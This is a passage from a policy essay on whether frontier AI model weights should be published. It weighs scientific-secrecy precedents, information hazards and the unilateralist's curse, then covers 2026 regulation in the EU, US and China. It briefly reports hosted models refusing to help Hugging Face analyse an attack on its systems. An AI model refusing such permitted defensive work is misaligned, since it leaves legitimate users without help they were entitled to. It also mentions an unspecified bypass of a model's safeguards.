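These exceptions largely explain why Bostrom and Gan disagree. Bostrom was considering companies that share a lot but can still win by withholding a final breakthrough or cutting corners at the end. Gan's result holds only if there is nothing left to win. Sharing only some of their work could be worse than sharing all or none of it, since companies with very small leads may fight hardest to keep them, though neither Bostrom nor Gan proves this.

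Publishing weights differs from the openness Gan describes, because a rival doesn't learn from the weights how the developer trained the model or what it is working on next. Open-weight models could still slow the leaders by making it less profitable to finish first. When Gan reduced the prize for winning from half of what the companies had at stake to a quarter, without changing how much an early finish improved their chances, the share of their computing that they used for the race fell from 50% to about 8%.

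## Do the reasons for existing exceptions apply to AI models?

Many people who want to restrict dangerous AI models don't think they are asking for anything new. Their argument from precedent goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists already withhold results that somebody could use to do grave harm.
2. Somebody could use certain AI models to do comparable harm.
3. Developers should therefore withhold those models too.

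*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, makes a version of this argument. It cites the Asilomar conference and the bird flu controversy as evidence that scientists may restrict the spread of their work when the danger to public health is severe. It argues that the problem is worse with AI, which could produce dangerous knowledge much faster. It also acknowledges that restrictions concentrate power and may slow work on countermeasures.

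Scientists have made exceptions to openness for dangerous work before, but these precedents justify less secrecy than people sometimes assume. The biologists at Asilomar restricted experiments but let people write about them freely, and both bird flu papers came out within about six months. The cryptographers' review scheme was voluntary. If AI developers followed these precedents, they would mostly delay releasing their models or have someone review them first, and would rarely keep them secret permanently.

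The second premise is fairly well supported for hacking but much less so for biology. The conclusion also holds only if AI models resemble the earlier results in the ways that made withholding those results sensible. *Beyond the Binary* argues for basing release decisions on demonstrated safety and the risk in context, not on "ideology or precedent", which would make the comparison unnecessary. But developers would still have to decide how much risk is too much, a question other fields have debated for decades.

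### A model is a working tool

Downloading a model gives someone a working machine, whereas someone who reads a paper about a bomb still has to build it. Shevlane considers this peculiar to AI research, where scientists build the things they study and then put them online for anyone to use. He says models spread with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because people initially treat them as scientific knowledge and not as hazardous machines. Reviewers ask whether a model performs as well as its makers claim and whether the makers have cited the right papers.

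The difference between sharing a finding and sharing the virus or model itself favours restriction. Merton's norm of common ownership covers findings, and it would be strange to read it as requiring Ron Fouchier to send samples of his virus to anyone who asked. A developer that describes its model in a paper but withholds the weights could say that it has still shared the finding.

The best reply is that an AI model is also much of the evidence for claims about it. Shevlane himself writes that "the best description of the model is the model itself", since other scientists need it to verify that it performs as described. Biologists complained about AlphaFold 3 on the same grounds. The law is also unclear about where research ends. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*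 (2025) finds arguments for and against counting the upload of a model as part of the research.

Publishing only the safe part of a model doesn't work. People can often share one fact and withhold others. In Shevlane's example, a sniffer dog shows the police whether a bag contains drugs but reveals nothing else about its contents. But a model's harmful uses aren't confined to a part that can be removed. Microsoft once published most of its chatbot DialoGPT but withheld the code that retrieves its answers, because some of them might be offensive. Users could get no answers without that code, but those who found a substitute online could get all of them.

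A company that hosts its model can allow some uses and refuse others. The distinction between findings and tools therefore gives a developer a decent reason to keep its weights private, but only if the developer gives scientists enough access to test its claims about the model.

### Restricting a model restricts harmless work

When American physicists stopped publishing on uranium in 1940, hardly anyone outside their field lost anything. Withholding a frontier model's weights also affects translators, hospitals and students who want to run the model privately. UNESCO expects restrictions to be proportionate, and one that mostly affects harmless users looks disproportionate, so this difference favours openness.

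Defenders of restriction can answer that developers should hold back particular abilities instead of whole models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents perform biological tasks relevant to security, suggests leaving the most hazardous abilities out of widely available models and giving them to accredited researchers with verified identities. Under this proposal, developers would suppress one of the tested abilities, evading checks on DNA orders, in every model and offer tiered access to the other two, designing DNA fragments and operating laboratory robots.

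OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 show how fine these distinctions can get when a company hosts its model. They treated medical diagnosis and sorting tweets by political sentiment as risky uses, although nobody had raised either as a concern with GPT-2. Shevlane thinks the controls explain part of this. With GPT-2, OpenAI could only choose whether to publish the model, so there was little point in discussing its uses in detail.

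The answer is much less convincing for open weights, because people can undo many such restrictions. It is weakest for hacking, where the realistic choice is often between publishing the whole model and hosting it. Hosting still allows most harmless work, but not all. For example, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its systems.

### Nobody may know what a model can do

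Leo Szilard and the board that reviewed the bird flu papers knew what harm they feared, but AI developers often don't know what harm a model could do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability. People can also improve a model after its release, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that these improvements can take it well beyond what its first evaluations showed. That paper calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and opposes any promise to publish regardless of the risks.

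This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but in the precedents, someone who wants an exception to openness normally has to name the danger. If being unable to rule out a danger were enough, a company could withhold any model forever.

A better approach is the one taken at Asilomar, where biologists didn't know whether their experiments were dangerous and so started with strict precautions, which NIH later relaxed. A developer could similarly host a model first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Shevlane points out that hosting helps with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people usually learn a technology's effects on society only once it is too late to reverse them. However, a model that behaves well behind a company's safeguards may behave quite differently once somebody removes them.

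### No rare materials

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the Atomic Energy Act "a ready precedent" for keeping sensitive AI research secret. But the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium reinforced nuclear secrecy, while someone who has a model's weights needs only computers to run it, though sometimes many of them.

An attacker needs almost nothing except information to obtain a working model. It is hard to say whether this favours secrecy or openness. It makes the information more important to protect. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" and argues that open science becomes a danger to civilisation if some technology allows catastrophic destruction with widely available materials. But it also means that no other barrier remains if the weights leak. In this respect AI is closer to cryptography,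 where academics rediscovered the British government's secret within a few years.

The best reason to think that restricting a model's weights can work is that few groups can afford to train a frontier model. GPT-3, for example, took roughly $5 million of computing. But the cost stops being a barrier once a rival has trained an equivalent model and published its weights. Restricting weights therefore seems most useful early, while few others could train a comparable one.

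### A company has no duty to publish

All of these precedents are exceptions to a duty to share, and a company that pays for its own research doesn't have that duty. Anthropic doesn't need an exception to keep its model weights private, just as a car maker doesn't need one to keep its designs private. The 1982 National Academies panel that wrote the four Corson conditions for restricting research concentrated on universities. It thought restrictions would be especially damaging there, because universities train students through research and had never set up broad controls on access.

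This helps companies that want to withhold, but it also complicates the argument from precedent. A rule that permits scientists to withhold a result doesn't require a company to do so. In July 2026, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines and help Moonshot compete with American companies that keep their weights private. A company can have business reasons to publish or withhold without taking a view on what scientists owe each other.

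Companies do take on part of the duty when they make scientific claims. A company that publishes in *Nature*, or asks the public to believe that its model is safe, wants the trust that scientists give to work others can check. This obliges it to share evidence more than weights, so gaps in its safety reporting are harder to excuse than keeping the weights private. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer aimed to tell governments about certain dangerous models but kept discretion over what to tell them, and made no commitment to publish evaluation reports for models it deployed.

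A company that has no duty to publish can still face legal limits on what it publishes. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, applied to private citizens, and the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an inventor who had no government secrets.

### The Corson conditions applied to three objects

A restriction is justified only if the technology meets all four Corson conditions. Applying them to AI means replacing the Soviet Union with anyone likely to do serious harm, which is a large change because criminals and states gain from different things.

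| Condition | A frontier model's weights | A paper on a training method | A safety-evaluation result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly, and people can apply it soon | Met, since the model already works | Met, since a rival can use the method in its next model | Met for the field, though a test score has few applications |
| It has direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques | Probably met, because of hacking | Met if the paper is detailed enough to follow | Not met by a score; perhaps met by the method behind it |
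| It would give an adversary a significant advantage soon | Met for small groups; doubtful for a state with its own models | Met for states and companies with large computers; not for a criminal gang | Usually not met |
| There is no other source, or the others guard it equally well | Met for a few months at most | Hard to know, since rivals may have found the method privately | Often met, if only the developer can test the model |

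On the second condition, the panel was most concerned about "recipes", the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a product. A detailed paper on training is a recipe, but model weights aren't, since people can run a model without learning how to make another. The panel was less concerned about most publications because know-how is rarely passed on in writing. That reasoning doesn't apply to weights, which give people the product of a developer's know-how even if they have none themselves.

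The third condition depends on which adversary we have in mind. Connor Leahy worried more about the GPT-3 paper than about the model, and Shevlane notes that several Chinese research groups went on to build similar models. But the paper was useless to a fraudster, who could have done quite a lot with the weights.

The case for secrecy is weakest for a safety-evaluation result. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that companies and countries may share an interest in warning each other when a new system could help criminals around the world, but that the methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive. Charnock and colleagues find that giving outside testers a company's internal results helps them verify its safety claims but weakens security somewhat. A company can often manage these risks by publishing the result and restricting the method. But the result is also the easiest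 of the three to keep secret, because nobody else can produce it without access to the model.

### When there is no longer one source

The case for withholding weights usually fails on the sole-source condition. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long after the first publicly available closed model with a matching score on a general index of ability several important open-weight models were released. The delay was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

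If Anthropic had relied on the four conditions to justify withholding Fable 5.1's weights, the justification would have lasted about nine weeks. But the index measures general ability, and a closed model may stay ahead for longer in a dangerous capability. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Withholding a model may do little to limit a particular danger if people can already get the same capability elsewhere. In OpenAI's tests before release, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on practical biology knowledge that could matter for weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well as gpt-oss. By this measure, withholding gpt-oss would have done very little to keep such knowledge from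 anyone.

The National Academies panel found that much of the technology the Soviet Union had acquired didn't matter to American security, partly because the United States had never been the only source. Many industry leaders wanted the government to lift controls promptly once a monopoly ended. By the same reasoning, a restriction on a model's weights should end when somebody publishes an equally dangerous model, though whether they should have published it is a separate question.

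### Two companies and a flaw in cryptography

The precedents fit some of AI models' discoveries much better than they fit the models themselves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that they were moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027.

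This is close to coordinated disclosure because there is a finding to protect, defenders can act on it, and a remedy will eventually exist. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that resists quantum computers. The sole-source condition is less clearly met, because the two companies that had the finding both guarded it but acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones.

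Anthropic did publish other results that week, including four papers on the newer cryptography that Martin (2026) describes in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. One presented a better quantum attack on this cryptography, but the attack would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported its security. Publishing these papers while withholding the weaknesses in current systems seems a sensible use of the existing exceptions, and nobody had to decide whether a model is a finding or a tool.

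### Information hazards

Even an announcement without any details can help an attacker, because it tells him there is something to find. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives a vocabulary for this. He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His long list includes three kinds that correspond fairly well to the objects in the table:

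- **Data hazard.** The danger comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a weapon's blueprint. A model's weights belong here, though they are more immediately useful than a blueprint.
- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. The finding that making language models bigger makes them much better was an idea hazard, if Leahy was right about GPT-3.
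- **Attention hazard.** Publicity directs people to an especially effective way of doing harm, even if the facts are already public. A safety evaluation can do this by reporting what a model is good at.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI models made beginners far more accurate on biological questions, and it describes this result as an attention hazard. The researchers published anyway, without operational detail, because hiding the result would have left governments and developers unaware of a growing risk. Their decision seems right, because people who might misuse a chatbot can try one without reading the paper, while officials who write the rules may not know there is a problem.

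Bostrom also lists hazards to a competitor's business, which companies tend to mention together with hazards to the public. The two can differ. If a rival copies a training method, the developer loses money, but the public may be no worse off. Bostrom notes that rules restricting information have often served special interests, that trying to suppress information can attract attention to it, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. Making exceptions is also hazardous, since each one may weaken the norm of truthful reporting. These points do not rule out secrecy, but they do mean that identifying an information hazard is not enough to justify it.

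### The least cautious holder decides

Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and each estimates in good faith how much the world would gain or lose if somebody published one. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.6 and +0.3, which average −0.95. Three of the companies think publication would be harmful, but the fourth publishes its model, so the others' restraint makes no difference.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a general problem. If each holder has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and they err independently, the chance that at least one of *N* holders goes ahead is

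1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the true value of publishing is −1 and the errors in companies' estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a company will wrongly favour publication about 16% of the time.

| Companies that could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

In this example, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. This problem arises even though nobody is greedy or reckless, and commercial motives would make it worse. Frédéric Joliot was in the fourth company's position when he rejected Szilard's plan in 1939.

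To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a vote, or defer to an existing institution. If they can't communicate, each can estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a holder should publish only if its estimate of that value exceeds 0.54 when there are two holders, and 1 when there are four.

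The formula probably exaggerates the problem for AI companies, since they read the same research and run similar tests. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each additional company adds less risk. Giving every company or government a veto over publication would create the opposite bias, toward withholding too much, because a single pessimist could block it.

Critics also object that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay responding to the paper, adds that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done some good when scholars were too deferential,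 but they suspect that modern science, which gives prizes for originality, is much less biased toward deference.

The objection is strongest for safety evaluations. An employee who reveals that a company has hidden a bad test result is much like Ellsberg, and the public can use the information to protect itself. The objection is weaker for model weights, because a company that wrongly withholds them can still publish them later, while publication can't be undone.

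## Who decides what is released?

As of December 2026, the developer usually decides whether to publish a model's weights, sell access to it or keep it for internal use. Some governments require tests and paperwork, and in June the American government showed that it could take a model off the market. Rules differ so much between countries that a model one government restricts may compete with one that another government lets a company give away.

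### Company policies

The largest developers have written policies on release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets danger levels for areas such as biology and hacking, and requires stronger safeguards before the company releases a model that reaches "High". An internal group reviews the test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision, overseen by a board committee. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, because restraint achieves less once a similar model is out, but it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards.

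American companies were also starting to follow an unwritten rule of publishing weights only for models behind the frontier, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) observed. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, which was stronger and closed. Meta, long a champion of open weights, delayed its largest open model and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable ones. This practice is a sensible precaution and also good business, since a company loses few customers by giving away a weaker model than the one it sells.

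The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, notes that since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI, the government's testing centre, examine their models before release. The testing is voluntary, so CAISI can warn a company but can't block a release.

### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The developer is exempt from the first two requirements if it publishes the weights, and information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

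This partial exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the weights are public.

The amount of computing is a rough guide to danger. A common estimate is six times the number of weights a model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in its training. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that is

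6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25,

nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, used only about 37 billion weights for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. That is a third of the threshold, although DeepSeek reported better scores than Llama's on most tests. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, but it has to notice the model first.

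The EU AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal would work for a hosted model but not for weights people had already downloaded.

### American export rules and published weights

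American export controls mostly don't apply to software and technology that anyone can get without restriction. A developer therefore generally doesn't need a licence to put its model's weights online for everyone, but it might need one to send unpublished weights to a single foreign customer.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its Framework for AI Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Just Security, an American law and policy site, notes that the framework left out open-source AI. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime.

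In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2026) reads the main export control statute as covering technologies with both civil and military uses, such as commercial AI, but adds that open-source software complicates matters. The Commerce Department could perhaps narrow its definition of published software, but it would then face the free-speech arguments that Daniel Bernstein used against the encryption rules. It also still couldn't stop foreigners from sharing weights they already had.

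### The June order and the withdrawn models

On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators could work together on software flaws, and for a framework under which the government could examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Just Security stresses that both were voluntary. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that, under one clause, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

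Ten days later the government stopped a model anyway. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, alerted senior White House officials on 12 June to a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The Commerce Department then told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

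The department later reversed its decision, and the models became available again after a few weeks. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. The government had restricted hosted models, whose users never receive a copy, but its export rules didn't cover open weights, which anyone could keep.

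It is also unclear how voluntary the rest of the system is. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a few government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary preapproval regime in practice.

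The government reportedly finished the review framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release details. Congress has not passed a law requiring models to be approved, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any mandatory scheme without a plausible statutory basis. The June order to Anthropic relied on existing export law.

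The administration published neither its tests nor its standards, so it can't easily show that it treated Anthropic fairly, and bad motives are hard to rule out. It had been feuding with the company for months over limits on military use of Anthropic's models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported the suspicion that the feud was the real reason for the order. There is no proof of that, and officials may have had good reason to worry about the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

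### China's support for open release, and its limits

At an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against reading too much into that line, because Xi also called for "security and controllability". The government wants both and, at the time, hadn't decided how to balance them.

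Open release has been useful to China. It puts Chinese technology into products around the world, attracts investors and talent to Chinese start-ups, and undercuts expensive American services. It also lets companies with too few chips reach users they couldn't serve themselves. Webster thinks Beijing could stop releases if it wanted to, and that a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to make it do so than fear of dissidents, whom the state already watches closely.

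Nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as barring public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expected a tiered system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

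On 16 October the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays an explanation from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV:

- China would ban the export of large models trained on what it calls "core data", and restrict models of any size trained on "important data".
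- It would ban the export of agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure, and restrict other agents above a set level of performance.
- The thresholds for large models are 10^26 calculations in training, 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten for capability.
- Open-source technology would get an automatic licence, which the account described as "immediate reporting and export".

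The top-ten threshold moves, because a model drops out of the top ten once enough rivals overtake it. This is roughly how a restriction should work if its purpose is to protect something nobody else has. The other two thresholds are fixed, so a model could stay above them long after it had become ordinary.

China's draft AI export rules would not count hosted access from abroad or already public technology as exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. Stan reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration and received rights to open-source release and overseas licensing.

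The think tank CNAS (2026), introducing its analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models. An automatic licence would do little to restrict releases by itself, but the government would have to be told about each one, which would make it easier to stop a release later.

| Place | Hosted models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
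| European Union | No approval needed; safety duties above the risk threshold; the Commission can order withdrawal | Less paperwork below the threshold; the same safety duties above it; copies remain after a withdrawal |
| United States | Officially voluntary review; the government used export law to stop two models in June | Export rules generally don't apply once anyone can download the weights |
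| China | Detailed rules for public services inside China; the draft doesn't treat foreign access as an export | Registration for certain transfers; automatic licences for open-source technology under the draft |

### The July letter

In July 2026 there were reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as both opposing researchers and start-ups that wanted broad access. Two days later, 25 organisations signed an open letter that Nvidia had put together. OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 77 signatories.

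Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. It says open weights also let customers control their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But it says defenders need models as good as the attackers', that many researchers will find more flaws than a few companies will, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It asks the government to fund shared datasets and computing, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

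Most of the signatories would make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips the models run on, Dell sells the servers, Microsoft rents out computers, and Hugging Face distributes the models. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz invest in start-ups that would like cheaper AI. Some of their arguments are still good. The letter is easy to sign because it doesn't ask any company to publish anything. OpenAI and Google could support it while continuing to sell access to closed models.

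Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open weights without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using open weights would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

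Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, whether or not it published the weights. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue the wrong goals. He proposed three measures:

- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling
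- deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of somebody else's
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed, while exempting weaker ones

He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. He feared that a model might help somebody quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years at best. He wanted testing to settle such questions.

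Testing can't settle every question about release. A test beforehand can show what a model can do, but whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on how fast people patch their systems or get vaccinated. Amodei's proposal is still better than deciding on principle, and it would bind Anthropic too. But the measures on chips and distillation would mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a clear interest in them.

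Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) that Anthropic just wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He considers distillation a form of learning, not theft, and thought the complaint hypocritical from a company that had paid a large settlement over a library of pirated books. He doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. He also thought restrictions would backfire, because developers around the world would build on Chinese models instead of American ones.

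Masnick doesn't sell AI models, and he is right that opposing a ban on open-weight models means less if other policies make those models much worse. But his headline overstates this point. Developers could still publish open-weight models they had trained on their own data, and a safety test wouldn't make a good model bad.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, accused the company of inconsistency because it had made the letter's argument on its own behalf when Washington withdrew Fable 5. This seems a bit unfair, since a company can support government oversight and still object to a particular decision. Transformer reports that in June Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to how it had handled Fable 5.

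### Does restriction concentrate power?

The Stimson Center's worry about concentrated power became more concrete in June, when foreign customers of Anthropic lost access because of a decision by a government they couldn't vote for. Stimson expects some countries to respond by choosing Chinese models, which they can run themselves. It also suggests that a government could use safety reviews to punish a company it dislikes.

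Companies can misuse this control too. When Anthropic detected a risky question to Fable 5, it switched the user to a weaker model and told them so, unless it suspected distillation. AI researchers were dismayed by the hidden switches, and on 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and made them visible. A scientist who tested Fable 5 in those two days might have published results about the wrong model, which couldn't have happened with weights on their own computer.

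Stimson nevertheless concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. Stimson objects mainly to making such restrictions permanent.

Publishing weights spreads some kinds of power more than others. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues pointed out that people use "democratising AI" to mean at least four things: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing decisions about it. Open weights clearly help with use and development. But a company that publishes a dangerous model makes a decision for everyone without asking them, which is not democratic in the fourth sense. In another 2023 paper, Seger and colleagues accepted that openness can prevent a few large companies from controlling AI. They still concluded that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least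 at first, and that developers should look for other ways to provide the same benefits.

A country that can download a model for free may still depend on foreign developers. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. Europeans could keep a model they had already downloaded, which is an advantage over a hosted one, but they would still rely on Chinese developers for the next version.

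### Open by default, or open once shown to be safe?

AI Frontiers' article argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. It says regulators should consider how likely and how bad a harm is, and how confident they are in that estimate. Filters on hosted models are one defence among many, since banks can block payments and DNA suppliers can check orders. The article predicts "digital feudalism" if everyone has to rent their tools from a few companies. By August 2025 people had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, which gives some idea of how much adaptation closed models prevent.

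The article says that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That was defensible in August 2025, but it is much harder to defend for hacking after Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. The rule still holds, because it allows restrictions once there is good evidence. The article would even accept requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share it with the government and write down their reasons for releasing.

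Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations, emphasise that governments promoting open weights have mostly not dealt with the risks. *Beyond the Binary* sets out a corresponding policy, in which a model's degree of openness depends on its demonstrated safety. A developer might then publish a weak model at once, give vetted researchers access to a stronger one, and offer the most dangerous only as a hosted service.

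The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, since both would have an independent party test a frontier model before its weights are released. They differ on what the developer should do if the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be. AI Frontiers would let it publish, while a rule of demonstrated safety would make it wait. Since a developer can release a model later but can't take it back, waiting seems better for the few most capable models, though not for a model no more capable than those people can already download.

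R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks officials whether restricting one provider controls the capability or only decides who can use it easily. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules which penalise open weights would favour closed systems. Rules can treat open and closed systems alike without exempting open weights. Tech Policy Press published the view that banning open weights is a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

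### Reviewing AI research before publication

A reviewer who examines only finished models will miss papers that tell other companies how to build them. In 2021 Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, recommended that laboratories consider harmful consequences early in a project. It also wanted conferences to review potentially dangerous papers separately, so that the scientists judging a method's accuracy wouldn't also have to judge its effects on the world.

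Stanford University tried an even earlier check. Researchers who wanted certain AI grants had to describe their project's possible harms to a panel and answer its questions before they received the money. The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year, and 58% of the researchers surveyed said the process had influenced their design. This suggests that researchers will accept a review that comes while they can still change their project, though it doesn't show that the review prevented any harm. Biologists now review dangerous experiments in a similar way.

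Reviewing every AI paper would be impractical. The NSA's voluntary scheme for cryptography covered a very small field, while the NeurIPS conference alone received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. Reviewers would have to concentrate on a few subjects, such as methods that make frontier models much cheaper to train. Companies already keep many of these methods secret, so a review requirement would mostly affect universities.

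In the United States, compulsory review would also face free-speech challenges, because courts are very suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they publish. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to act quickly and go to court itself to justify a ban. A law on AI papers would probably need at least those protections. Federally funded work faces a further obstacle in NSDD-189, which directs agencies to either classify research or leave it unrestricted.

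Weights may get less protection than papers. Judges sided with Bernstein partly because programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech but held that the government could regulate what the code did. That reasoning would fit a rule against publishing weights quite well, though a researcher could answer that scientists publish weights so that others can check their claims about a model.

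### Three possible deciders

The choice is roughly between the developer, an independent board of scientists, and a government body that issues licences.

| | Developer | Independent scientific board | Government licensing body |
|---|---|---|---|
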